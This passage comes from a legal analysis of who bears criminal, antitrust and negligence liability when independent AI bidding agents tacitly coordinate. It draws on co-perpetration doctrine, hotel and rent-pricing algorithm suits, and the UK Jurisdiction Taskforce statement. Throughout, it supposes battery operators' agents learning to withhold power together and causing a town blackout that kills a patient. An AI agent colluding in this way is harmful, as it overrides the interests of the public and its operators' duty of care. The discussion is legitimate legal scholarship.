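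The best-known example is a Swiss case in which two young men decided on impulse to roll a boulder each down a slope into a river, without checking whether anyone was below. One boulder killed a man fishing from the bank, but nobody could establish whose it was. A court that required proof that each man caused the death himself would have to acquit both, although one of them had certainly killed the fisherman. The Swiss Federal Court convicted both in 1987. Thommen's *Criminal Law* (2018) lists the decision among the landmark cases of Swiss criminal law. The decision fits awkwardly with the court's usual language, however, because in a later case about a group killing, reproduced in the legal database Omnilex, the court described a co-perpetrator as someone who *intentionally* works together with the others.

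A German court faced almost the same question and decided it the other way. *Wider die fahrlässige Mittäterschaft* ("Against negligent co-perpetration") (Puppe, 2004) describes two burglars who broke into a factory and did not dare to switch on the lights. They took turns striking matches and threw them away still burning, and one match set fire to a bale of cloth and then to the building. The court in Schleswig acquitted both of negligent arson because nobody could prove who had thrown that match.

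German supporters of the idea rely more on the leather-spray case, which Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided in 1990. A company's managing directors voted unanimously not to recall a leather spray that was making customers ill. A simple majority would have been enough, so each director could say that the others would have outvoted him. The court called the directors co-perpetrators and found that their combined votes had caused the later injuries. It did not hold that people can become co-perpetrators through carelessness, but many academics wanted the same result for a merely negligent board. Puppe thinks the whole movement grew out of this one case.

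Japan accepts negligent co-perpetration within limits. In 2001, a crush on a footbridge in Akashi killed 11 people at a fireworks festival. The officer in charge of police at the site stood trial, but the deputy chief of the local police station faced charges only in 2010, after the time limit for prosecution had expired. The charge was valid only if the two men were co-perpetrators, because the officer's trial would then have paused the time limit for the deputy chief. Japan's Supreme Court held in 2016 that co-perpetrators by negligence must together breach a shared duty of care. The officer had been directing police at the scene and the deputy chief had been assisting the chief at the station, so their duties differed and the case against the deputy chief ended.

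### Why critics say it punishes people for what others did

Puppe objects to the idea because a negligent person has failed to take care, and "each fails alone" (in German, *jeder versagt für sich allein*). A court may hold such people responsible for what their own failure caused, but not for someone else's failure, however similar. She admits that the idea is tempting, because it seems wrong that a man who carelessly killed someone should go free only because a friend was just as careless.

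With intentional crimes, the shared decision to commit the crime justifies treating another person's act as one's own. Supporters of negligent co-perpetration need a substitute for that decision, and Puppe criticises their main suggestions. One is a joint project, but a project can be described as broadly or narrowly as one likes. Her example is the doctors in a hospital, whose joint project could be to anaesthetise the patient, to operate, to cure the patient or to run a hospital. Each description brings in a different set of people. The burglars also had a joint project, which was to light up the factory. Another suggestion is a shared duty of care, as in Japan. She thinks no such duty exists, because the law can always state a duty so that it falls on one person, even when several people have identical duties.

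A third proposal is that when a board votes in secret, each member who votes yes offers the others a plan and accepts theirs. Puppe contrasts these voters with a gang who attack someone without discussing it first. The attackers can see one another and decide how far to join in, whereas the voters only happen to want the same thing. If wanting the same thing were enough, people who wished for a crime, and knew that the others did too, would all be guilty once one of them committed it.

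She also thinks the voting problem has a simpler solution. Suppose a board of five votes unanimously for a motion that needs only three votes. Any member's vote, together with two others, is just enough to pass the motion, and that group of three would fall short without it. Each vote is therefore a cause, and no member has to answer for another's vote. The same reasoning applies to each of the three fleets in the blackout, because any two of them withholding is just enough to darken the town. If that is right, negligent co-perpetration is needed only in cases like the boulders and the matches, where the evidence doesn't show who did it. These are also the cases in which someone who was careless but didn't cause the death is most likely to go to prison for another person's act.

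This is probably the strongest objection to using the doctrine in criminal trials, but it has much less force against the town's claim for compensation. Puppe herself notes that German civil law would make both burglars pay for the whole fire, and she defends this by arguing that somebody has to bear the loss and the careless should bear it before the victim does. A criminal court inflicts a new harm on the defendant rather than sharing out an existing loss, so it must establish the defendant's own guilt.

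Work on AI has not gone as far as the Swiss court. Coco mentions that extending international crimes to cover negligence could ensure accountability for people who design or deploy AI without enough caution, and a Council of Europe discussion paper lists negligence in designing, training or using AI systems among the forms of punishable conduct. Either approach would make a company's staff answer for their own carelessness, while negligent co-perpetration would also make them answer for that of a rival's staff.

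### The three versions of the blackout

To see how far the two routes extend responsibility, suppose a patient who depends on a ventilator at home dies during the blackout.

In the version where the operators agree to hold back supply, finding a common plan gives its supporters most of the result they want. Such an agreement between competitors can be a crime in several countries, including the United States, so the plan may well be criminal from the start. The agents are only tools for carrying it out, and each operator is responsible for all the withholding. Responsibility for the death is harder to establish. Under the Tadić rule, the operators could share it if they foresaw that somebody might die and if at least one of them committed a crime, such as manslaughter, by going ahead. Even the blackout would probably not meet the International Criminal Court's stricter standard. The operators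 would say they expected the price to rise, and their agents to sell, before the lights went out.

Selling bidding software does not by itself make the developers in this version parties to the plan. A developer who learned of the deal and adjusted an agent to carry it out would be a party, or at least a knowing contributor. The first view is most useful here because it lets a court examine both the operators and whoever knowingly equipped them.

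In the shared-forecast version, whether there was a common plan depends on what the operators understood when they subscribed. If the forecaster told each of them that its rivals had joined and that everyone would earn more by waiting, and each subscribed on that basis, a court could reasonably find a tacit plan that included the forecaster. If each operator only bought a good forecast, the three shared a supplier but had no plan. Negligent co-perpetration might extend slightly further, because operators who hand over private data, knowing that their rivals are doing the same, have arguably created a danger together. But each operator dealt only with the forecaster, whereas the two men on the slope made a decision with each other.

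Neither route works for the learned version. The extended form adds further crimes to an existing plan, but these operators had no plan and undertook nothing jointly. If two strangers had by chance rolled boulders down the same slope on the same afternoon, even the Swiss court would have had no joint decision to rely on. The people whose guilt is in question are the operators, who may never have looked at what their agents were doing, even if the agents themselves arguably resemble the wordless gang more than the secret voters because each watched what the others bid and adjusted to it. It would be different if the operators had noticed the pattern, understood that it depended on all three, and left their agents running to keep it going. They would then have knowingly continued a shared course of conduct, though knowing what a rival is doing still falls short of agreeing to it.

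### Protocols and marketplaces

Companies that never negotiate with each other may still choose the same infrastructure. Their agents may use the same communication protocol (a shared format for exchanging messages) or trade on the same marketplace built for agents. Someone extending the first view to the learned version might argue that this choice is the missing joint undertaking.

Adopting a protocol can't count as a common plan as a general rule. It is lawful and usually has nothing to do with any particular harm, so it fails the requirement that the plan be criminal or at least involve a crime. If it counted as a joint risky activity, every user would be responsible for every other user's carelessness, including that of companies that joined years later. Puppe's question about the hospital applies here too. The joint project of companies on a marketplace could be described as exchanging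 messages, trading power, keeping the town supplied or keeping prices high, and the choice of description would decide who is guilty.

A narrower claim is more plausible. Suppose the three battery operators together design a protocol that lets their agents tell each other how much charge they have left. An engineer warns them that the agents could use this to hold back power at the same time, and they go ahead without any safeguard. They have jointly chosen the feature that creates the danger, much as the two men did on the slope. If the patient died, a Swiss court might well treat them as negligent co-perpetrators. A Japanese court would also ask whether they shared a duty, which they might if they had jointly taken on the job of making the protocol safe. A fourth company that later connected its agent to the protocol, without knowing of the warning, would have had no part in that decision.

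Marketplaces differ in that one company usually writes the rules and the others accept them. A trader who clicks to accept standard terms has made an agreement with the marketplace, but perhaps not with the other traders. The terms could create a joint duty, for example by requiring all battery operators to together keep a reserve for evenings when electricity is scarce. If they all ignored it, a court could at least apply the Japanese test. Without a term like that, prosecutors would need evidence of an understanding among the traders themselves.

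## The case for inferring an agreement from parallel conduct

Competitors who fix prices seldom put it in writing, so courts in competition cases have been deciding for most of a century when they may infer an agreement from what firms did. Supporters of the second view would let a court infer an agreement among the three battery operators in the same way, even without a message or a confession.

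Such a finding can greatly increase what the victim recovers. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. Anyone whose business or property suffers from a violation can recover three times the loss, all of it from any one participant. A US court that inferred an agreement to withhold could therefore order a single battery operator to pay £27 million for the town's £9 million loss. That operator could not then claim shares from the other two, because the Supreme Court refused in 1981 to create such a right. The family of the patient who died in the blackout would have to rely on some other law, since this one does not compensate personal injury.

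### Turner and Posner on tacit coordination

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. If one cuts its price, the other can match it within the hour, so neither gains much by cutting. Both may keep their prices high for years without ever discussing them. Lawyers call this conscious parallelism. It is most likely in an oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers.

Donald Turner, a Harvard lawyer and economist, argued in *The Definition of Agreement Under the Sherman Act* (1962) that this kind of parallel pricing is not an agreement that the law should punish. Every sensible seller considers what affects its profits, and when there are few sellers, that includes how the others will respond. Turner's point about remedies has proved harder to answer. A court that condemned the two stations would have to tell them what to do instead. It could order each to set its price as if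 the other would not react, but nobody can run a business that way, and to check compliance a judge would have to work out the right price for petrol.

Richard Posner, then a law professor, replied in *Oligopoly and the Antitrust Laws* (1969) that having few sellers does not automatically lead to high prices. One seller has to raise its price first, the others have to follow when they could have taken its customers, and all of them have to keep resisting the temptation to cut prices. Posner saw this as a kind of offer and acceptance, in which a seller that raises its price invites its rival to do the same, and the rival accepts by doing so. On this view, a tacit understanding is already an agreement, and courts can deter it like any other agreement, by making it unprofitable.

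Posner later ruled, as a judge, on a case of this kind, in which customers accused four American mobile phone companies of conspiring to raise the price of text messages. In 2010 he wrote the appeals ruling that let the suit go ahead. The complaint alleged that the companies had exchanged price information at trade association meetings, had all switched to the same pricing structure, and had then raised prices by a third while their costs were falling. In 2015, with the evidence in, he wrote the ruling that ended the suit, *In re Text Messaging Antitrust Litigation*. The customers' most striking document was an email in which a T-Mobile executive called a price rise "colusive" (his spelling). Posner did not think this proved an express agreement, and he held that tacit collusion is lawful. He added that it probably should not be banned, because under a ban a seller in such a market would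 not know what price it could safely charge unless it could show that the price only just covered its costs.

So as a judge, Posner ended up close to Turner, at least on remedies. The case also shows that an early ruling can be a poor guide to the outcome, since the same suit, before the same judge, survived a motion to dismiss but didn't have enough evidence to reach a jury.

### What American courts accept as evidence

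The Supreme Court's most generous ruling on inferring an agreement was *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). In 1934 the manager of a Texas cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter that named all eight as addressees. He wanted them to make the cheaper cinemas, which showed films later, charge at least 25 cents and stop including the chain's best films in double bills. A distributor that imposed these terms alone risked losing business to the others, but each could see from the letter that its rivals had received the same demand, and they largely complied. The Court held that the trial judge could infer an agreement among the distributors. It also said that no earlier agreement was necessary, because it was enough that they knew the plan called for concerted action and took part.

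Lawyers now call this pattern a hub-and-spoke agreement. The hub, here the cinema chain, deals separately with several competitors, the spokes. An agreement among the competitors is the rim. Without it, there are only separate dealings with the hub.

The Court limited the inference of agreement from parallel conduct in *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954). The owner of a suburban cinema near Baltimore asked the distributors for newly released films, and they all refused. But each had a good reason of its own to prefer the big downtown cinemas, which sold more tickets. The Court upheld the jury's verdict for the distributors and held that conscious parallelism is not in itself a conspiracy.

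The Supreme Court applied that limit to the first stage of a lawsuit in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007). Customers alleged that the regional telephone companies had agreed to stay out of one another's territories. The Court found that each company had obvious reasons to stay in its own territory even without an agreement, and it required a complaint to allege facts that make an agreement plausible. This requirement is an obstacle in cases about software, because plaintiffs must meet it before they can demand the documents that show how a program works.

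Courts use the term *plus factors* for circumstances that can support an inference of agreement. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey and its neighbours, lists at least three kinds. The first is a motive to conspire. The second is conduct against the firm's own interests, meaning conduct that would be irrational in a competitive market. The third is evidence of a traditional conspiracy, such as signs that the firms gave each other assurances. The first two prove little in an oligopoly, because a handful of sellers always have a motive to keep prices high and may each lose by cutting them, whether or not they have an agreement.

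### Concerted practices in Europe

European Union law prohibits agreements between competitors and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation without reaching an agreement. A firm may adapt intelligently to what its rivals do or what it expects them to do, but it may not have direct or indirect contact with them that removes the uncertainty about how they will behave.

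The European test for inferring coordination from parallel conduct alone is about as strict as the American one. Wood pulp producers from several countries announced their prices a quarter in advance, and the announcements tended to match. The European Commission inferred that the producers had coordinated. In the *Wood Pulp* judgment (1993), the Court of Justice held that parallel conduct proves coordination only if coordination is the only plausible explanation. Court-appointed economists found another explanation. Customers wanted advance notice of prices, and news travelled so fast that producers could react to each other almost at once. The Court annulled the Commission's finding.

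EU law goes further when there has been some communication, even a one-way message from a platform. About 30 Lithuanian travel agencies sold holidays through a shared online booking system called E-TURAS. In August 2009 its administrator sent them a message through the system announcing a 3% cap on online discounts, then changed the software to match. Agencies could still offer bigger discounts, but only by taking extra technical steps. In *Eturas* (2016) the Court of Justice held that if an agency knew of the message and did nothing, a court could presume that it had joined a concerted practice. Evidence that the message was sent did not by itself prove that an agency had read it. An agency could also rebut the presumption by publicly distancing itself from the cap, by reporting it to the authorities, or with other evidence, such as a record of regularly giving bigger discounts.

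*Eturas* would fit the shared-forecast version of the blackout well if the forecasting service had told its subscribers that their agents would now hold back on tight evenings, and the operators had read this and carried on. The fit is less clear if the notice goes only to the agents, which may process thousands of notices that no employee ever opens. Since the ruling depends on what each travel agency knew, a court would first have to decide whether an operator knows what its agent has processed.

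### Two rulings on the same hotel software

Cendyn sells software that recommends room prices to hotels. Guests sued Cendyn and its casino-hotel customers over prices in Las Vegas, and other guests sued over prices in Atlantic City, New Jersey. The two suits reached different federal appeals courts.

The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, decided the Las Vegas case in August 2025, and FindLaw's *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* reproduces the opinion. The guests had claimed that the hotels agreed among themselves to use the software and follow its prices. The trial judge dismissed that hub-and-spoke claim and the guests abandoned their appeal on it, so the appeals judges had to assume that the hotels had no such agreement. The remaining claim was that the hotels' separate licences with Cendyn, taken together, had pushed prices up.

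The judges upheld the dismissal of this claim too. They reasoned that a licence left each hotel free to set its own prices and did not reduce its incentive to compete. They compared Cendyn to a market research firm that tells several hotels how much their guests like to sleep late. The hotels might all start charging for late check-out, but they would still be competing for the same guests. The plaintiffs alleged that hotels gave Cendyn private data, but not that Cendyn used one hotel's data to advise another. In a footnote, the Ninth Circuit wrote that its analysis "might change" if Cendyn had shared such data among the hotels. The court also left open whether a firm restrains trade by letting an outside company make binding pricing decisions for it.

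The American Antitrust Institute, which campaigns for stronger enforcement, asked the full court to reconsider. *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* objects that the ruling exempts a class of agreements from the *rule of reason*, the ordinary inquiry in which a court weighs a restraint's harm to competition against its benefits. The objection is serious, but it does not address whether an agreement can be inferred. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in April 2026, which sets no precedent.

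In July 2026 the Third Circuit revived the Atlantic City case, where the hub-and-spoke claim was still at issue. It took the guests' allegations as true, as a court must at this stage, and began with two kinds of parallel conduct. The hotels had all used Cendyn's software from mid-2018 on, and prices and occupancy had followed similar patterns across the hotels. Between 2017 and 2019 the hotels' combined occupancy fell by 8% while their room revenue rose by about 22%. In 2022 they rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. One defendant, the Hard Rock, fits this pattern badly because it opened only in 2018, its prices show no clear trend and its occupancy mostly rose.

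The hotels argued that adopting the software at different times over 14 years did not suggest a conspiracy. The court answered that the alleged conspiracy lay in their continued use of the software, regardless of when each hotel had signed up. It added that a program that learns from data may become a means of collusion only later, once enough competitors supply it with data. Developers of AI agents should probably take note, because continuing to use a product can be collusive even if buying it was innocent.

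The judges then found plus factors of all three kinds.

- The hotels had a motive, since they had struggled financially for years after the 2008 recession and faced few competitors.
- They seemed to act against their own interests. A casino makes most of its money from gambling, so a casino-hotel with empty rooms would normally cut its prices to get more gamblers through the door. These hotels kept their prices up.
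- There was some evidence of a traditional conspiracy, including the exchange of private data through the software, meetings at industry events and a sudden change in how the hotels priced their rooms. A Cendyn executive had publicly urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom".

The guests also alleged that the hotels accepted Cendyn's recommendations 90% of the time. Only hotel staff with special permission could override a price, and Cendyn scored each hotel on how often they did. The court thought such a high rate supported an inference of agreement. It did not matter that the hotels could reject a recommendation, because competitors who agree on prices are fixing them even if they sometimes depart from the agreement. The figure deserves some caution because it comes from Cendyn's own statements about its clients, and the Las Vegas complaint cited the same 90% from Cendyn's marketing.

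The trial judge had dismissed the case because the alleged conspiracy had no "rim", meaning an agreement connecting the hotels to one another. The Third Circuit found that connection in what the hotels knew about each other. According to the complaint, each hotel understood that its recommendations drew on private, up-to-the-minute data from all of them, and that the others knew this too. Each could therefore follow the recommended price without worrying that a rival would undercut it. Similarly, every distributor in *Interstate Circuit* could see from the letter who else had received the invitation. The trial judge had also wanted to know exactly how the software combined the hotels' data. The appeals judges thought this unfair to the guests, who could not explain how a secret program worked before seeing any of Cendyn's documents.

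The court accepted that companies can use the same software innocently. A research group that supported the hotels had asked whether petrol stations with the same pricing formulas in their spreadsheets would count as conspirators. The judges replied that such programs work separately for each business, whereas Cendyn's allegedly used everyone's private data to set prices for most of a market. They used a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting head of the Federal Trade Commission. Under that test, if a man named Bob may not collect every competitor's confidential pricing plans and then tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably may not either.

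### How far the two rulings conflict

Lawyers disagree about how the two rulings fit together. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) presents the second as a break with the first, and Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, think it may lead to Supreme Court review. Holland & Knight (2026) see an emerging consensus instead. On their reading, a claim can survive if the plaintiffs allege that competitors supplied private data and the software pooled it to recommend prices, and fails if they cannot. Morrison Foerster's *Algorithmic Collusion Theories Check Out Time* (2025) had already described claims failing for this reason in other hotel cases, including one over software from IDeaS that a court dismissed in July 2025.

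| | *Gibson* (Las Vegas, 2025) | *Cornish-Adebiyi* (Atlantic City, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement in dispute | Each hotel's licence with Cendyn | An agreement among the hotels to follow Cendyn's prices |
| Private data | No allegation that one hotel's data shaped another's prices | Alleged pooling of all the hotels' data |
| The 90% acceptance rate | Hotels may simply trust the advice or find it convenient | Supports an inference of agreement |
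| Higher prices, emptier rooms | Ordinary pursuit of profit | Against each hotel's interest unless its rivals did the same |
| Result | Dismissal upheld | Case goes ahead |

Holland & Knight are closer to the truth on the legal rule. Both courts accept that hotels break the law if they agree to follow a third party's prices, but not merely by buying the same product. The *Gibson* judges expressly left the question of pooling undecided. Paul Weiss' *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino Hotels* accordingly describes the later case as the first appeals ruling to directly address how to plead an algorithmic hub-and-spoke agreement.

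The courts differ more in how they interpret similar facts. The Las Vegas guests had also complained that hotels stopped trying to fill their rooms and began charging fewer guests higher prices. The Ninth Circuit saw nothing suspicious in a firm pursuing profit, although it was assuming that the hotels had no agreement. The Third Circuit treated the same change as one of the strongest signs of an agreement and wrote that "we can think of no other explanation".

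That last remark goes too far, because figures in the court's own footnote suggest another explanation. Gambling's share of the Atlantic City industry's revenue fell from about 72% in 2017 to about 55% in 2019, while the share from rooms rose from 11% to 19%. A hotel that saw rooms becoming a larger part of its business might decide on its own to stop giving them away. The higher room prices would account for some of the shift, so the figures aren't conclusive. The guests will need better evidence at the next stage, as the judges acknowledged, and *Text Messaging* shows that they may not find it.

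### RealPage and why settlements decide so little

RealPage, a Texas company that sells software that recommends rents to landlords, has faced more litigation of this kind than anyone else. Renters began suing the company and about 50 large landlords in late 2022, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). The federal government and several states followed in 2024. Oregon's version of the claim, as summarised in *Court Sides with Attorney General Rayfield* (Nguyen, 2026), is that landlords had to give RealPage information that competitors normally keep to themselves, such as rents, discounts and which flats were about to become vacant. RealPage then allegedly pooled this information, recommended rents and pressed landlords to accept the recommendations automatically.

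In the Justice Department's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al.*, federal prosecutors alleged two agreements: one to share and use the landlords' sensitive information, and another to use the software to align their prices. The distinction could be useful in the battery case, where it may be much easier to show that operators agreed to share data than that they agreed to withhold power.

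The Justice Department announced a settlement with RealPage in November 2025. RealPage's software may no longer use competitors' private data when it recommends rents. RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old, and it may not model local effects for any area smaller than a state. It must also remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned competitors' prices, and accept a court-appointed monitor. A judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). Under similar terms, the battery operators' forecasting service could not have used that evening's charge levels in its forecasts.

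The renters' class action produced much more money. According to Hausfeld's *RealPage Federal Antitrust Class Action*, a federal court in Tennessee gave final approval on 15 October 2026 to 37 settlements with 41 defendants, worth $359,925,000 in total. That averages a little under $9 million per defendant, for rents that tenants across the country paid over seven years. The case continues against other defendants, according to Robins Kaplan's *RealPage Federal Antitrust Class Action*.

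Several state claims are also pending:

- Nine states are still suing RealPage. A court refused to dismiss their case around the start of October 2026, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026).
- New Jersey's antitrust claims survived a motion to dismiss in May. Koenig (2026), in *RealPage And Most Landlords Must Face NJ's Antitrust Claims*, reports that the judge relied on the allegation that all but one of the landlords had largely ceded their pricing decisions to RealPage.
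- Maryland added four landlords to its own suit in June, as the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Names Four Additional Defendants* (2026) records.
- In July a judge held that New Jersey, Maryland and three other jurisdictions can seek fines and court orders against RealPage and the landlords but cannot claim money for their residents, because the private settlements already cover those claims. Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals* describes the ruling.

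None of these settlements establishes that the landlords had an agreement. Baker McKenzie's *Department of Justice Reaches Proposed Settlement with RealPage* notes that the federal deal included no financial penalty and no finding of wrongdoing. The landlord LivCor agreed to pay $7 million and to stop using other landlords' private data to set rents, but the Colorado Attorney General's *LivCor Consent Judgment* (2026) states that LivCor denies any violation and that the judgment is not evidence of one. A judge can approve a class settlement as fair to the class without deciding whether the plaintiffs would have won.

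The size of the payments isn't strong evidence either. A landlord that lost at trial could owe three times the overcharge on every defendant's flats, with no right to make the other defendants contribute, so it might sensibly pay several million dollars to settle a case it expected to win. The threat of joint liability can therefore produce compensation without anyone proving an agreement. Supporters of this view may be content with that, but such settlements give companies little guidance on what their agents may lawfully do.

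### Other suits over shared software

Judges have disagreed about how strictly to treat such an agreement once a plaintiff has plausibly alleged it. The judge in the RealPage class action decided in 2023 to apply the rule of reason. In *Duffy v. Yardi Systems*, a Seattle suit over rival rent-setting software, another federal judge ruled in December 2024 that the alleged scheme would be illegal *per se*, meaning without any inquiry into its effects. He reasoned that the landlords had accepted Yardi's invitation to trade their private data for the ability to charge more. Allegations of pooling can be enough to start a case and still turn out to be wrong. In a separate California case, a state court examined evidence of how Yardi's software worked, found in 2025 that it did not use other landlords' confidential data for its recommendations, and ruled for the company.

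In June 2026, drivers in California brought a similar claim against petrol stations. Law360's *Marathon, BP Accused Of Using Algorithm To Fix Gas Prices* reports that the retailers allegedly broke state antitrust law by giving confidential data and pricing decisions to a company called Kalibrate. The defendants include Walmart, according to PYMNTS's *California Consumers Sue Gas Stations Over AI Price Fixing* (2026). Law360's *Airlines Hit With Broad Antitrust Suit Over Price Info Exchange* describes a suit that two passengers filed in November against the largest US airlines over their shared data hub.

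Cendyn, RealPage, Yardi, Kalibrate and the airlines' data hub each had the same role in these suits as the forecasting service has in the shared-forecast version of the blackout, and so did E-TURAS. In that version, the town's lawyers would have plenty of evidence, including the pooled data on how much charge each fleet had left, what each operator knew about its rivals' subscriptions, and how closely the agents followed the forecasts. Their case would be weakest on self-interest, because a battery operator has an innocent reason to wait. A casino that leaves rooms empty loses the gamblers who would have slept in them, but a battery that holds its charge at six o'clock can sell it at seven. The lawyers would have to show that the agents held back more than this reason can explain.

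Responsibility is simpler to assign when the parties have actually agreed. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, pleaded guilty to fixing prices with other sellers. The sellers had agreed on prices, and their use of pricing software to carry out the agreement made no difference to his guilt.

### Agents that share nothing

In the learned version, where each agent only watched the market, the usual plus factors give a court very little evidence of an agreement. All three operators would like higher prices, as every seller would. Each agent acted in its operator's interest, given what the other two were doing. Nobody shared private data or gave assurances. The Ninth Circuit describes lawful parallel conduct as the product of watching competitors' decisions under "the pressures of an interdependent market", which is close to how these agents learned. The Third Circuit would probably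 reach the same result, since it distinguished Cendyn's program from software that each business uses separately.

It would make little difference if all three agents ran on the same underlying model. Without pooled data or some understanding among the operators, the model would be like the spreadsheet in the petrol station example. A court would need evidence about the people around the agents, such as evidence that the operators discussed their agents' settings at a trade conference, or that one of them told the others it would leave its agent alone if they did too. In Europe, a notice from the electricity market might be enough if it invited the operators to let their agents wait and they all read it and said nothing. But an operator who merely notices the pattern in its own results and profits from it is in the same position as the owner of one of the two petrol stations.

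Posner's 1969 argument would go further, because he treated tacit coordination as agreement. On that view, an agent that holds back might be making an offer, and an agent that follows might be accepting it. But Posner was writing about sellers who knowingly choose to coordinate, whereas the battery operators may have chosen only which agent to buy. To find an agreement, a court would have to attribute to each operator a choice that only its software had made, and then treat those three choices as a meeting of minds.

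AI weakens one half of Turner's case. He thought it useless to order managers to ignore how their rivals will react, because they can't forget what they know. But an operator can retrain an AI agent or cut off its access to rivals' past bids, and can test whether its behaviour changes. In 2018 the economist Joseph Harrington proposed that the law prohibit certain kinds of pricing algorithm, so that nobody would have to prove an agreement, and some legislatures have since reduced what plaintiffs must prove to establish an agreement. The other half of Turner's case still holds, because somebody would have to decide how much power a battery may hold back at six o'clock when its operator expects a better price at seven, and Turner doubted that judges were the right people to do it.

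## The case for holding each party to its own fault

On the third view, a court asks separately whether each company was careless and whether its carelessness contributed to the harm. The court doesn't need to find a plan. Operators who have never spoken can each be careless, so this view might work for the learned version of the blackout, where the operators had neither a common plan nor an agreement. It also avoids Puppe's objection to negligent co-perpetration, because no company is held responsible for a rival's mistakes. And it gives every company a reason to take care with the one agent it controls, whatever the others are doing.

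Most such claims would be for negligence, which is part of tort law, the law of civil wrongs that don't depend on a contract.

### The UK taskforce's position

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded in its legal statement of July 2026 that English law can already deal with harms from AI. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) quotes the taskforce as finding "no conceptual reason" why negligence cannot apply to AI failures. AI systems are unpredictable and opaque, and their users have limited control over them, but the taskforce thinks courts have handled equally difficult technologies. It expects judges to extend existing precedents step by step, by analogy, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*.

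The statement is narrower than that conclusion might suggest. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce confined it to non-deliberate harm, which excludes the version of the blackout where the operators agreed to withhold. Whittaker, who belonged to the expert group behind the statement, notes that it also leaves out competition claims, such as those over hotel and rent-setting software. The statement doesn't bind any court, although courts have often cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities.

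The taskforce expects contracts to decide most questions of liability within a supply chain. If an operator's licence requires the developer to cover losses from faulty bidding, that clause determines who bears those losses between them. But suppose the town sues one operator and the company that developed that operator's agent, and has no contract with either. The family of the patient who died on a ventilator joins the claim. The claimants must prove that each defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused damage of a foreseeable kind that the law compensates.

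### Duty

Whether a company owes a duty depends partly on its place in the supply chain. The taskforce gives the example of a tool that helps radiologists read scans. Its developer may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to spot. The company behind a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty for uses it couldn't foresee. A battery-bidding agent resembles the radiology tool, because it has one obvious use and its developer can anticipate what might go wrong.

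A developer may also take on a duty by issuing updates to deal with known risks. A&O Shearman find this surprising, since it could discourage developers from fixing their products. They expect the pressure to issue updates to be stronger, because a developer that owes a duty anyway could be in breach for failing to issue one.

The town also faces an obstacle unrelated to AI, because English law holds people liable for doing harm much more readily than for failing to help. An operator whose fleet withholds power has failed to add to the town's supply, not damaged it, and could argue that it had no duty to sell at six o'clock. The claimants would need to show something more, such as an undertaking by the operator to supply power in a shortage.

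The claimants might instead argue that the operator created the danger. The taskforce recognises creating a "source of danger" as a possible basis for liability when somebody else misuses an AI system, but expects such cases to be rare. The best version of the argument is probably that the town had come to rely on batteries that normally sold in the early evening, so an agent that suddenly stops selling is a bit like a driver who brakes hard on a motorway. The argument is respectable, but a court could easily reject it. This difficulty doesn't arise when agents cause harm by doing something, such as all discharging at once and overloading a transformer.

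### Breach

If the court finds a duty, it then asks what a reasonable company in the defendant's position would have done. It would probably look at industry guidance, expert evidence, and how the company chose and tested its AI. The taskforce's examples of carelessness mostly concern professionals, but several also apply here, including buying a new system without proper checks, using it without understanding it, and failing to oversee what it produces.

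A careful developer might test its agent in simulated shortages, alongside copies of the agent and imitations of rival agents. It might then limit how much power the agent can hold back, or at least warn its customers. A careful operator would read the warning and watch the results. An operator whose fleet earned unusually well on tight evenings for months, and who never asked why, would find it hard to show that it had overseen its agents. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that a negligent policy may concern what an agent accepts from others as well as what it offers them. In the shared-forecast version, an operator could be careless by letting its agent follow the forecasts unchecked.

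Suppose the claimants say the agent should have had a reserve rule requiring it to sell at least 20 of its 40 megawatts whenever the market warned of a shortage. The operator replies that the rule would have been useless because, with both rivals withholding everything, the town would have had 70 megawatts instead of 50 and would still have lost power.

But a court judges breach by what the company could have known beforehand, and the operator couldn't have known that both rivals would withhold. When only one of them does, the rule raises the supply from 90 megawatts to 110 and prevents a blackout. The rule also works if all three fleets adopt it, because the supply is again 110 megawatts. The operator gives up the chance of a better price on half its power on a few evenings a year. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that courts weigh the burden of a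 precaution against the seriousness of the harm. On that basis, the claimants have a fairly strong case.

### Causation

The operator's argument about the 70 megawatts is much stronger at this stage. Under a strict but-for test, all three operators could be careless and none would be liable, because each could argue that the other two would have caused the harm anyway.

English law has an exception, which the taskforce added to the final version of its statement. Mishcon de Reya say it applies when several parties each breach a duty of care and contribute to a single harm, but no one contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause it. A claimant then need only show that a party's breach made a *material contribution* to the damage. Courts have mostly used this rule for industrial disease and clinical negligence, but the UK Supreme Court recently endorsed it as a more general principle.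 The taskforce sees "no reason in principle" why it couldn't apply to AI.

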